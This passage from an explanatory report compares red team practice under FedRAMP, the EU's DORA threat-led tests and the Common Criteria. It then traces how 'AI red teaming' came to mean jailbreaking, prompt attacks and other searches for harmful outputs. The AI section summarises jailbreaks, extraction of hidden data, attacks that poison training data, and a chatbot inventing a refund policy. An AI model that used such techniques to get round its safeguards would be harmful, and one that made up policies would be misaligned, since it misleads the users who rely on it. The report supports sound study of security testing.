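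This makes it odd that FedRAMP refers providers from CA-8(2) to the *Penetration Test Guidance*. A provider that applied the guidance literally to its red team exercise would have let the team's emails through and bypassed its own firewall. The exercise would have followed the baseline's advice but tested very little of the provider's ability to stop an attack.

### What the 2026 rules changed

In May 2026, FedRAMP renamed its Moderate and High impact levels Classes C and D, and began calling an "authorisation" a "certification". On 24 June it released the Consolidated Rules for 2026 and moved its older Revision 5 documents to a legacy section of its website (FedRAMP, 2026, list of site updates). According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the section is meant to keep the history available without confusing anyone about current requirements.

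There are now two types of certification. Rev5 certifications still use the SP 800-53 controls. The newer type, 20x, uses Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of a desired result, such as "Logs are persistently reviewed and audited."

For Rev5, the change to penetration testing was larger than providers could have expected from the March proposal, in which FedRAMP listed edits to the CA family but none to CA-8. In June, FedRAMP decided to remove most of the values it had set for the blanks in NIST's controls, along with nearly all of its extra guidance on individual controls. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) gives two main reasons. The old values forced commercial services to fit a government model, and providers treated each minimum as a maximum. If FedRAMP asked for something every 30 days, providers promised it every 30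 days, even if they did it daily.

That argument is persuasive for routine tasks that a well-run company automates anyway, but weaker for red team exercises, which are expensive and can embarrass the managers who commission them. FedRAMP had never set a value for CA-8(2), so no minimum was holding ambitious providers back, and they already had all the freedom that the new policy extends to other controls.

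FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring (CA)* keeps CA-8 in Rev5 Classes B, C and D, and CA-8(1) and CA-8(2) in Classes C and D. But CA-8(2) no longer refers to the guidance, and FedRAMP sets no testing frequency for CA-8. The one remaining note on CA-8 makes penetration testing part of "vulnerability detection" and subject to its rules.

Those rules, in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), apply to both types of certification. Providers must look for vulnerabilities persistently, using suitable techniques such as scanning, bug bounties, threat intelligence and penetration testing. On 13 October FedRAMP added CA-8, CA-8(1) and CA-8(2) to the controls related to this rule. The rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. FedRAMP (2026) chose the December date to fit a directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

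Under one of the new rules, which reverses the 2022 approach, providers "SHOULD NOT weaken the security of information resources" to make scanning or assessment easier. Letting testers bypass a firewall would weaken security in this way. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) explains that "SHOULD NOT" allows exceptions if the provider weighs the consequences and documents its decision. A provider could therefore still admit the assessor's traffic through a narrow opening and explain why, but testing with the defences on is now the default. Penetration tests may become more realistic but find fewer of the flaws that a firewall masks.

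FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to examine CA-8(1) and CA-8(2) every year for Rev5 Classes C and D, and CA-8 every year for Class B. Assessors must also check that each measure has its intended effect by examining the measure itself, not just documents or screenshots. This gives them a better reason to object to the weak exercise from the previous section, with its single announced email. For existing Rev5 providers, these rules apply from the first assessment that starts after 1 January 2027.

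However, the provider now decides how often to test, so a yearly assessment of the control does not guarantee a yearly exercise. FedRAMP has also dropped the separate assessment plan and report, which used to contain the rules of engagement and the penetration test results. Assessors instead summarise their findings for each control in a shared record. NIST's wording still provides some protection for Rev5 services, because CA-2 calls for an authorising official to approve the assessment plan and CA-8(2) calls for exercises to follow the applicable rules of engagement.

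The 20x certifications have no equivalent of CA-8(2). None of the indicators in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists CA-8 or its enhancements as a related control, even though FedRAMP revised most of those lists on 13 October. The closest indicator, on whether the provider's security investments are effective, refers to CA-2(2), which a provider can meet with a scan. Other indicators call for providers to review their incident response procedures and test their recovery from incidents, but none calls for a simulated attack.

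| Certification | Penetration test | Red team exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Rev5 Class B | Required; the provider sets the frequency | Not required |
| Rev5 Classes C and D | Required, by an independent team; the provider sets the frequency | Required; the provider defines it |
| 20x Classes B and C | One of several suggested ways to detect vulnerabilities | Not required; CA-8(2) appears only as a related control |

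A 20x provider still has to satisfy an assessor that its techniques are appropriate, and the assessor might reasonably expect a penetration test from a company that holds sensitive data. But the provider could argue that bug bounties and automated tests do the same job, and it would have a fair case for software flaws. Classifying the red team exercise as vulnerability detection makes it easier to overlook the exercise's other purpose, which is to test the people who respond to an attack. The rule does cover "processes" that fail to operate as intended, so an alert that nobody reads at the weekend could count as a vulnerability, but a provider that only tests software would not find it.

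20x is meant to replace Rev5 altogether. FedRAMP announced the first full 20x Class C certification on 2 November 2026, and it will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027. It expects existing Rev5 certifications to end no later than 2029, while *Time for a Change* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says they will likely end by the close of 2028. FedRAMP's only express requirement for a red team exercise is in Rev5, so it will end with Rev5 unless FedRAMP adds one to 20x. It could do so in a later revision, since FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* says it plans to revise the rules every year.

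## What makes a simulated attack realistic?

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required the largest banks, insurers and trading venues to undergo a red team exercise, which it calls a threat-led penetration test (TLPT), at least every three years. Despite its name, the test covers staff and procedures as well as software, and the defenders do not know it is happening. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) specifies much of what NIST leaves open in CA-8(2), including who attacks, for how long, and with what information.

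The method predates the law. CBEST, the UK's version, began in 2014, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024), and the Carnegie Endowment (2019) dates the first Dutch tests to 2016. The European Central Bank (ECB) published a common framework called TIBER-EU in May 2018, and the Commission modelled its regulation on it. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), written for the banks that the ECB supervises directly, the law states what a test must achieve, and TIBER-EU, which is not binding, explains how to do it.

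| Step | Time allowed | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Project plan, code name and test leader | Within 3 months of the authority's notification | Article |
| Scope of the test | Within 6 months of the notification | Article |
| Threat intelligence | About 4 weeks; 4 to 6 in TIBER-EU | Recital and guidance |
| Attack plan | 2 to 3 weeks | TIBER-EU guidance |
| Attack on live systems | At least 12 weeks | Article |
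| Testers' report | Within 4 weeks of the end of the attack | Article |
| Defenders' report, replay and joint exercise | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack | Article |
| Summary and remediation plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority's confirmation that both reports are complete | Article |

Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, and they are not legally binding on their own. If a bank uses all the time allowed before and after a 12-week attack, the test will take about 62 to 65 weeks, plus the wait for approvals.

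### Choosing the targets and the attackers

For the bank that receives the payroll agency's monthly payment file, the test starts when its TLPT authority, a public body such as the central bank, notifies it. The bank lists its critical or important functions, proposes which ones the testers should attack, and gives a reason for each one it leaves out. It has to consider, among other things, how much the financial system depends on a function and how easily another firm could take over that function. For each function in scope, it also sketches "flags", the objectives the testers will try to reach. One flag for salary payments might be to change a payee's account number in a file the bank has already accepted.

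The bank has an incentive to leave its weakest systems out of the test, so both its management body and the authority must approve the scope.

An outside threat intelligence provider then studies the bank as an attacker would. It looks for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, vulnerable software, and revealing posts by employees. It also profiles the groups or types of attacker most likely to target the bank, and proposes scenarios with different attackers and TTPs. The head of the bank's control team selects at least three. The intelligence report must include one scenario that threatens service availability, one that threatens data integrity, and one that threatens confidentiality. For this bank, a hostile state might try to stop payments on payday, a gang might divert salaries, and a corrupt employee might copy customer records.

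The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) allows one of the selected scenarios, called "scenario-X", to be based on a threat that nobody has yet seen, because intelligence about past attacks is a poor guide to new ones. Allowing only one such scenario keeps the test tied to evidence about real attackers.

The Commission also sets minimum experience for the people involved. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in this kind of testing and at least two other testers with two years each. Together, they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. A firm that cannot find such a team may hire a less experienced one if it deals with the added risk. Some firms may use their own staff for two tests out of three, with the authority's approval, but banks that the ECB supervises directly must always hire external testers. All firms must use an external intelligence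 provider.

### Keeping the test secret

Defenders who knew about the test in advance would distort the result, so only the testers, the intelligence provider, the authority, the bank's management body and a small control team are told. They refer to the test by a code name where possible. The blue team includes the help desk as well as the people who monitor the network, so the test can reveal whether help desk staff reset passwords for strangers.

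The control team needs to learn about any alarm quickly without revealing itself. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance for control teams notes that their members are usually not part of the blue team, so they must arrange a way to find out what it is doing. If an analyst spots the testers, the control team contains the alarm and then proposes how to continue in secret. It needs the authority's agreement before it tells any defender about the test. A directly supervised bank may lose its attestation, the document confirming that it has completed a valid TLPT, if secrecy is breached.

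The authority appoints a test manager and at least one alternate, who follow the test from start to finish. The authority validates the membership of the control team and approves the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan. It can also stop the bank from hiring unqualified testers. The authority supervises the test much more closely than an SP 800-53 assessor does, since the assessor usually arrives after the exercise is over. A bank is more likely to be candid with someone who isn't also inspecting it, and the Commission encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank in their ordinary work during the test.

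### Twelve weeks of attack, with some help

The attack plan names the simulated attacker in each scenario and describes its motives, flags and expected route. It also lists the techniques that the testers may and may not use, and schedules time for getting in, moving through the systems and getting out. The testers then attack the live systems for at least 12 weeks and report to the control team and the test managers at least weekly. The ECB expects the testers to look for another route when one is blocked, as a real attacker would, but changes to the approved plan need the consent of the control team's head and the test managers.

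Twelve weeks is long for a test, but a real attacker may prepare for months and doesn't have to obey the law. So the control team can give testers who are stuck a "leg-up", which is information or access that helps them reach the next stage. The plan sets deadlines for this. For example, if nobody has fallen for the testers' phishing emails by the end of week four, the control team might give them an ordinary employee's laptop. The ECB advises control teams not to hand over a flag or switch off a security control as a leg-up. FedRAMP's 2022 guidance had providers switch off a control by bypassing their own firewalls.

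A leg-up changes what the result means. Suppose the testers fail to get in for four weeks, receive the laptop, and reach the payment system nine days later. The bank's outer defences held for four weeks against this team, and its inner defences lasted nine days against someone who already had a laptop. This does not mean that the bank can be robbed in under six weeks. The testers must list every leg-up in their report, which lets readers separate the two findings.

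Sometimes the defenders detect the testers and the test can't continue in secret. As a last resort, and with the authority's approval, the two sides may then work together for part of the remaining time, which the Commission calls "limited purple teaming" (red mixed with blue). In "catch-and-release", the defenders let the testers carry on after detecting them. The two sides can also play out a more complex attack as a war game, or jointly check whether a particular security measure works. This time counts towards the legal minimum of 12 weeks, even though the test is no longer fully covert.

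### Replay, repairs and attestation

When the attack ends, the control team tells the blue team about the exercise. The testers describe each step they took, and the blue team checks its logs and records which steps it detected. Both sides replay the attack together, then try things the testers had no chance to do, such as taking another route into the payment system. In these sessions, the bank can find out why an alert went unread, which the testers could not see from outside.

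The bank then writes a remediation plan. For every finding, it has to give the root cause, the proposed repair, the person or department responsible, the expected completion date and the risk of doing nothing.

Finally, the authority issues the attestation. It states when the test took place, which functions it covered, how many days the attack lasted and whether the bank used its own testers. It does not have to include how many flags the testers reached. TIBER-EU has no pass or fail, so a bank that lost every flag can receive the same attestation as a bank that stopped every attack. A pass mark would give banks a strong reason to choose easy scenarios. A bad result still has consequences, because the supervisor sees the summary of findings and the remediation plan.

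### Where safety limits realism

A TLPT takes place on live financial systems. According to the Commission, the risks include crashes, damaged systems and lost or disclosed data. The control team assesses these risks beforehand, and its head can suspend the test if it threatens to cause serious disruption. Testers must not destroy equipment without authorisation, change data in an uncontrolled way, or deliberately interrupt a critical function. The ECB's guidance also bans blackmailing, threatening or bribing employees.

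Some of these rules remove the most important part of an attack. One scenario must concern the loss of a service, but the testers may not stop the service. They can only show that they have the access needed to halt salary payments on payday, so the bank does not learn how long it would take to recover. The testers also can't bribe a clerk, so in the insider scenario the control team might give them a clerk's account. The test then shows what a corrupt clerk could do, but not how easily a criminal could corrupt one.

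The test also covers only part of the bank's response. The control team has to stop the blue team from calling the police or the national incident response team, as it might in a real incident. The control team may also have a dangerous flaw repaired as soon as the testers report it, which protects the bank but may close the route the testers were following.

These limits seem right for live payment systems, and a bank can use other methods, such as a weekend recovery drill, to examine some of what they exclude. But readers of the results may forget the limits, and a report that the testers "did not disrupt payments" means very little if the rules forbade them to try.

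### Scoring the attacker's resources

A TLPT is built around one organisation and its likely attackers. A firewall maker can't be that specific, because it sells the same product to thousands of customers who face different attackers. It could instead say how capable an attacker the product can withstand. In a lecture on financial-sector testing, Buuri (2026), of the Bank of Finland, ranked attackers from least to most skilled: automated attacks, opportunists and activists, organised crime, and nation states.

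The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products, use numbers for this kind of ranking. Following the evaluation method, ISO/IEC 18045, evaluators score each attack on five factors and add the scores to get the "attack potential" that someone would need to carry it out.

The scores below are for an invented attack on the gateway through which the bank's employees log in from home. An expert spends seven weeks looking for a flaw in the gateway's software, using design documents that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement. She writes a complex program to exploit the flaw and needs a few hours of access to the bank's gateway to use it. The last column scores the same attack after somebody has published the flaw and a program that exploits it.

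| Factor | Points available | Original attack | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 2 weeks: 2; 1 month: 4; 2 months: 7; 3 months: 10; 4 months: 13; 5 months: 15; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 | 7 | 0 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; experts in several fields: 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0; restricted: 3; sensitive: 7; critical: 11 | 3 | 0 |
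| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; several bespoke kinds: 9 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **21** | **4** |

The evaluators compare the total with a fixed scale:

| Total | Attack potential needed | The product resists attackers up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | No level |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
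| 14 to 19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| 20 to 24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

A product is only as strong as the easiest attack that works against it. If the original attack is the easiest, the gateway resists attackers with moderate potential but not those with high potential. Once the exploit is public, the same gateway, with its code unchanged, doesn't reach even the lowest level of resistance.

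Any tool that reduces the effort an attack takes has a similar effect. *Financial infrastructure 2026* (2026), a report by Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, describes how advanced AI models let attackers find software flaws faster and on a larger scale. If such a model cut the expert's seven weeks to one day and nothing else changed, the total would fall from 21 to 14 and the gateway would drop by one level. A certificate based on the original score would overstate the gateway's resistance.

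The score is easy to compare across products, but it leaves out who the attacker is. A layman who needs four months scores 13, and so does an expert who needs one day and has sensitive design information (six points plus seven). The first might be a patient teenager, and the second a former employee of the gateway's maker. A bank would defend against them differently, but it can't tell from the total which one to expect. The point values are also conventions. Nobody has shown that two months of work is exactly equivalent to having a sensitive document, though both add seven points.

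### Six components of a realistic attack

Despite these differences, the TLPT rules and the Common Criteria deal with much the same set of questions about an attack.

| Component | TLPT | Common Criteria | If a test leaves it vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | At least three scenarios, usually based on known groups or types of attacker | One of four levels of attack potential, with no identity | Testers imitate whomever they find easiest |
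| Goals | Flags in systems that support critical functions | Threats listed in the product's security specification; no points | A harmless break-in counts as a success |
| Means | Permitted TTPs, used by experienced testers | Expertise and equipment, up to 17 points | A weak team makes the defences look strong |
| Knowledge | An intelligence report, plus any leg-ups | Up to 11 points | Nobody can tell whether an outsider could repeat the attack |
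| State of the defences | Live systems, with defenders at work and unaware | The product set up as its instructions prescribe, with no defenders | A result from a laboratory passes for a result from real life |
| Time | At least 12 weeks | Up to 19 points, plus up to 10 for access | A flaw that takes a month to find looks like no flaw |

The components can partly replace one another. The ECB advises giving the intelligence provider only information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time. A leg-up likewise gives the testers in a day what might take a criminal half a year to obtain. The Common Criteria similarly allow points for knowledge to replace points for time. A short test can therefore fairly imitate a long attack, provided that the testers receive the right information and the report records this.

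The state of the defences is harder to replace. If no analyst was on duty, or the one on duty knew the attack was coming, extra time or knowledge can't show whether an analyst would otherwise have noticed it. The Common Criteria can do without defenders because its certificates cover only the product.

A TLPT has the same gaps in coverage as any other red team exercise, so it does not replace ordinary penetration tests. The Commission describes those tests as a detailed and useful way to examine the technical weaknesses of a single system.

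### What the tests find

Authorities keep the results of individual tests secret because a TLPT report could show attackers how to break into the institution, but they publish some general lessons. The most detailed recent account is the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), which covers 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure.

The testers mostly imitated capable state groups, organised criminals and malicious insiders, but the weaknesses they exploited were often ordinary. Some firms had not patched their systems or had configured them inconsistently. Employees kept passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares, and some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Once inside, the testers benefited from accounts with too many privileges and networks with too few internal barriers. Some firms failed to notice the early stages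 of an attack, or the removal of data, because their monitoring was poorly adjusted.

The Bank also counted 469 "successful tactics" across the 13 assessments, an average of 36 each. It doesn't say how many attempts failed, so readers can't work out a success rate from this figure. A single intrusion also involves many steps, so a tester who has taken over one account may quickly add several successes to the count.

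The previous year's findings were similar, with weak passwords, excessive privileges, unpatched systems and staff who fell for deceptive messages. They also included two problems that only a test with active defenders could reveal. Some firms detected the testers but failed to contain them. Others had no separate channel for coordinating their response, which can let an intruder read the defenders' plans. The 2025 report mentions neither problem, but that does not show that firms have solved them, since each report covers a different round of assessments.

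Norges Bank found a similar pattern in the Norwegian tests. Security is consistently high in systems exposed to the internet, but not always behind the outer defences, where an attacker may be able to gain more privileges and move between systems. This is a good argument for leg-ups, because without them a team that failed to get past the outer defences could report nothing about the weaker security behind them. Norges Bank also found that firms spend heavily on security products without adapting them enough to their own systems, which weakens detection and may create false confidence.

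One of its lessons is that many firms rely on the same security suppliers and software, so an attack that hits many customers at once could leave them all waiting for the same supplier's help. Only a comparison of several tests could show this, however realistic each bank's test was.

None of these publications shows that firms suffer fewer or less harmful attacks after TLPT. Danmarks Nationalbank's *TIBER-DK/TLPT* page says the realism of the Danish tests, which began in January 2019, makes their results tangible and effective, but Danmarks Nationalbank runs the programme. The tested firms are also unusually large and closely supervised, and De Nederlandsche Bank and Deutsche Bundesbank's *When Will My Entity Learn the Most from a TIBER Test?* advises firms to have basic security in place first, so that the test produces a manageable number of findings. Even so, testers made substantial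 progress in some of the best-defended firms in Europe by using badly stored passwords and telephoning the help desk.

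## What did "red teaming" come to mean when it was applied to AI?

The first AI red teams attacked machine learning systems much as other red teams attack networks. Within about six years, "red teaming" covered almost any organised search for bad behaviour in an AI system, and its definition had gradually stopped including an attacker.

### Attacking machine learning like other software

Microsoft dates its AI red team to 2018, while CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) says that Ram Shankar Siva Kumar launched it in 2019. Siva Kumar told CSO that his job at the time was to imitate foreign states and other persistent attackers. The team tried to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of machine learning systems, the same three properties that US agencies use to rate a system's impact level. WIRED's *Microsoft's AI Red Team Gloriously Leaps from Hiding* (2023)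 describes an early operation against a cloud service that relied partly on machine learning. The team found a way to make the service unusable for others, known as a denial-of-service attack, and showed that it worked on an offline copy.

In October 2020, Microsoft, MITRE and several partners released the Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Matrix, a counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on machine learning. It is now called MITRE ATLAS.

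Definitions from this period still include an attacker. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) defines a red team exercise as a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often by dedicated teams that try to adopt "an attacker's mindset and methods". *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes red teams as professionals who look at a system as an adversary would, to find exploitable weaknesses. It suggests that AI red teaming could grow naturally out of the cybersecurity community, with some new expertise.

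The meaning of "red teaming" had begun to widen before ChatGPT appeared. Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams to stress test* (2022) reported that the teams at Microsoft, Meta and Google looked for bias as well as security flaws. Bias can occur without an attacker, as when a hiring model used as intended ranks women below equally qualified men.

### From break-ins to bad answers

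Testers of models that produce text and images still acted as adversaries, but they tried to make the model produce something its developer did not want, rather than break into a system. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) recounts that the company brought in outside experts in early 2022 to test its image generator DALL·E 2. That year, DeepMind researchers used one language model to write test questions that might provoke another into offensive replies, and Anthropic researchers paid crowdworkers to provoke a model by hand.

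Siva Kumar told CSO Online that the attacks Microsoft's team had used on older machine learning systems no longer worked on GPT-4, and that the team had to rethink what red teaming an AI system meant. Before Microsoft released its GPT-4-based Bing chatbot, dozens of its security and "responsible AI" specialists spent hundreds of hours probing it.

On 7 August 2023, Microsoft said that AI red teaming had taken on "a more expanded meaning". It now covered harmful content, such as stereotyping or the glorification of violence, as well as security. Red teams in security exercises play the enemy, but Microsoft's testers sometimes also played "benign personas", meaning ordinary users who intend no harm.

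Later that month, thousands of people tried AI red teaming at DEF CON, a large hacker conference in the United States. The White House co-hosted the red teaming event, and AI companies supplied eight language models. As CSET described in 2023, participants tried to make the models behave badly, for instance by confidently giving a wrong answer to a maths problem or revealing a fake credit card number. Of these two challenges, only the second resembles a break-in, because the organisers had hidden the card number in the system.

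The results showed how far the practice had moved from simulated intrusion. According to Foreign Policy's *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), the later analysis scored the chatbots on factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity. Some participants got a model to make up places. The researchers were also concerned about how easily a user could produce harmful content "purely by accident". A security exercise could hardly produce a finding like that, because its testers have a goal and choose each step towards it.

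### The executive order beside NIST's definition

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, officially defined AI red-teaming in the wider sense. The order directed NIST to write guidelines for AI red-teaming and required developers of the most powerful models to report their test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This is close to the 2020 definition, but it no longer includes plans and organisations as targets, and it replaces the "attacker's mindset and methods" with "adversarial methods". A tester can use an adversarial method, such as insulting a chatbot until it insults them back, without deciding who would do this or what they would gain.

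The table sets the order's definition beside NIST's definition of a red team exercise.

| Element | NIST: red team exercise | Executive order: AI red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Essential: the exercise is a simulated adversarial attempt | Optional: red teams that use adversarial methods "most often" do the work |
| Target | The organisation's missions or business processes | Any system that runs wholly or partly on AI |
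| Environment | Real-world conditions | "Often" a controlled environment |
| Developer | Not mentioned | "Often" a collaborator |
| Finding | Evidence of how well the organisation and its systems resist the attempt | Harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks of misuse |

The environment and the developer's role make the most practical difference. In a controlled environment, testers can try a model before its release, repeat a prompt a hundred times, and report what they find to the people who can change the model. They can also ask for dangerous material without exposing the public to it. But such a test cannot show whether the company's staff would notice a real attacker, or whether an outsider could get the same result without the developer's help.

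In security terms, this is closer to a penetration test, which NIST allows in a laboratory, than to a red team exercise. Neither kind of security test would count a chatbot's poor arithmetic as a finding if no attacker could use it, but the order does, as a "limitation".

The words "often" and "most often" also leave the definition very open. Both a covert attack on a live AI product and a friendly test with no adversary would qualify. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* noted that the definition was not limited to security and did not necessarily require adversarial attacks. The definition arguably also covered bug bounties, automated scans and ordinary penetration tests, and the Center warned against confusing these activities because each works differently.

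### Harm without an intruder

There was a good reason for the wider definition. Suppose the payroll agency adds a chatbot that answers employees' questions about pay and leave. Here are four ways it could do harm:

| What happens | Who suffers | Finding in a security exercise? | Finding under the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger tricks the chatbot into revealing an employee's salary | The employee | Yes | Yes |
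| A user has the chatbot write a convincing scam email and sends it to a pensioner | A third party | No: nobody has attacked the agency | Yes, as misuse |
| The chatbot invents a right to extra leave, and an employee books a holiday | The user | No: there is no attacker | Yes, as undesirable behaviour |
| The chatbot gives worse advice to employees who write imperfect English | Some of the users | No: there is no attacker | Yes, as a discriminatory output |

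A red team that looked only for intruders would report the first problem and miss the other three. The third resembles a real case described by CSO Online. Air Canada's customer service chatbot, which nobody had hacked, invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers, a customer relied on it, and the airline was held responsible for the mistake.

The attackers changed too. Curious users with time and imagination, rather than professional hackers, found many of the most important "jailbreaks", or prompts that get round a model's restrictions. Siva Kumar's team now keeps an attacker persona that it calls "a teenager with a potty mouth". Typing prompts can reveal both leaked private data, such as a salary, and bigoted remarks, so it was convenient to have the same people look for both and to call both searches "red teaming".

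### Testers who represent the public

NIST broadened the meaning further in AI 600-1, its July 2024 guidance on managing generative AI risks. NIST describes AI red-teaming as a structured exercise that probes a system for flaws "such as inaccurate, harmful, or discriminatory outputs". A second description adds stress-testing a model's safeguards. Neither description includes an attacker or the order's "adversarial methods".

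NIST lists AI red-teaming under "structured public feedback", together with focus groups, surveys and field tests. It tells organisations running these activities to follow the rules for research on human subjects, including informed consent and payment. NIST therefore treats the testers partly as research participants, whereas testers in a security exercise are contractors or employees with agreed permission to attack.

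The guidance distinguishes four kinds of red teaming by who does it. Members of the public can test a system they might use, drawing on their own experience, and this works better with large groups. Experts can test it in their own field, such as medicine or cybersecurity. In a combined exercise, experts might check or improve prompts that the public wrote. People can also work with a generative AI system that does some of the testing, which may cost less than using people alone.

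A bank planning a threat-led penetration test first asks who would attack it, then hires people who can imitate those attackers. NIST instead distinguishes its four kinds of red teaming by who does the testing. An employee who writes imperfect English can find out that the payroll chatbot serves her badly without imitating anyone. But she may not help predict what a criminal gang would do with it, so a team chosen to represent users can't replace a threat model.

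Hoda Heidari, of Carnegie Mellon University, described a related problem at a workshop in February 2024. The university's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reports her findings from six recent industry exercises. Their threat models were often broad, such as "risks to national security", perhaps to encourage testers to explore widely. She warned that this breadth can backfire by rewarding testers for concentrating on whatever is easiest to explore. Panellists at the workshop were still asking whether red teaming had to be adversarial.

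### Is it still red teaming?

After the 2023 DEF CON event, CSET questioned whether "red teaming" was the right term. It noted that some experts saw prompt attacks as closer to stress testing, which pushes software beyond its normal operating conditions, than to security red teaming. According to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had made a similar concession about the term in its March 2023 report on GPT-4.

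CSET's more serious objection was that prompt attacks can't test AI systems that don't take written instructions, and tend to draw attention away from attackers who steal the model itself, tamper with its training data, or use a connected program to extract private information. A company could truthfully announce that it had red-teamed a model without having tried any of these other attacks. CSET also warned that a law requiring "red-teaming" without a common definition could be interpreted in many different ways.

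CSET went back to DEF CON a year later and found a more rigorous competition. Participants now tested a single model and reported "flaws", which the organisers defined as significant violations of the model card, the document describing how the model should behave. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, participants also had to show statistically that their inputs were likely to produce bad outputs, which is a much better standard than one embarrassing reply. But if the model card is vague, few outputs will count as violations, just as CA-8(2) is easy to satisfy if an organisation fills in its blank with an undemanding exercise.

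CSET (2024) concluded that "AI red-teaming" had widely become shorthand for "prompt-based adversarial testing", at least among the people it met. Those with a security background still associated "red-teaming" with breaking into networks. CSET considered both kinds of testing important and thought neither could replace the other.

Singh and colleagues, of the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, also find prompting too narrow, but they want to widen the practice in another direction. After interviewing 26 people and observing three public events, they argue that testers should examine the organisation that built a model and the society that will use it, as well as the model's replies. They also ask who decides what counts as a problem. A developer can easily overlook a harm that its own staff never experience, which is a strong argument for asking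 the people who do.

Public events have so far given those people little power. Singh and colleagues point out that participants evaluate systems companies have already built and don't get to shape the ones still in development. The events may do more to teach the public how AI fails, which is useful, but a company could also hold one mainly for publicity. The interviews and observations cannot establish whether public testing finds more serious harms than a small expert team would, so the main arguments for it are fairness and the range of experience participants bring.

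Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, go further. They want red teams involved from the moment someone proposes an AI system, when the team can ask whether the problem needs AI at all, until the system is retired. In their view, red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking, and cybersecurity narrowed it into a contest. Their own history only partly supports this. It begins with a Prussian war game of 1812, in which the red pieces simply represented the enemy. The US military set up courses that taught officers to challenge assumptions only after the attacks of September 2001.

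*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) proposes treating AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Security teams would gain AI expertise, and AI testers would start examining the ordinary software around the model. This would address most of CSET's complaint. It fits the invented leave policy less well, because that failure involves no adversary.

### The definitions now in use

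NIST now publishes both meanings, the older one in its glossary and the wider one in AI 600-1. The order's wording also remained in use after the order was revoked. Six months later, Majumdar and colleagues gave a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in controlled environments and with the developer's collaboration.

The companies' definitions are at least as broad. In November 2024, OpenAI defined red teaming as a structured search, by people or by AI, for the risks a new system might pose. This definition requires neither an attacker nor an attack. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes "a practice for probing the safety and security of generative AI systems". *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, an April 2025 commentary in SC Media, describes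 a practice that still includes emulating real-world attacks, but in which testers can also play everyday users who cause a failure unintentionally. Microsoft also separates red teaming from measurement. The red team first identifies possible harms, which Microsoft then measures and manages.

By 2026, Siva Kumar's team included a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. But in July, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* acknowledged that finding many of the most dangerous failures requires expertise, languages or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully supply.

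AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, are bringing back the older meaning of red teaming. An agent connected to a payment system could pay a refund under a policy it invented, whereas a chatbot would only give the customer bad information. Testing the agent means examining databases, permissions and payment software, which security teams already know how to attack. Pete Bryan, the technical lead of Microsoft's AI red team, told CSO Online that agents combine the security risks of traditional software with the safety risks of AI. Microsoft still has separate teams for cybersecurity and AI red teaming, but they work together increasingly closely.

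## How much of the security practice do AI red teams follow?

AI red teams have published a lot about attacking models but very little about the planning and analysis that security testers do before an attack. The main evidence is *What Can Generative AI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, a 2025 review from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre that Carnegie Mellon University operates for the US Department of Defense. *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, by Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, reports that the SEI team systematically compared the two fields' research literature and found that the fields work mostly independently.

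Sinha and colleagues reviewed 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, then compared which stages of an engagement the papers covered. The examples in the second column below are invented and use the payroll agency's chatbot.

| Stage | Example | AI papers | Cybersecurity papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-engagement | Agree with the agency which attacker to imitate and what is out of bounds | None | Some |
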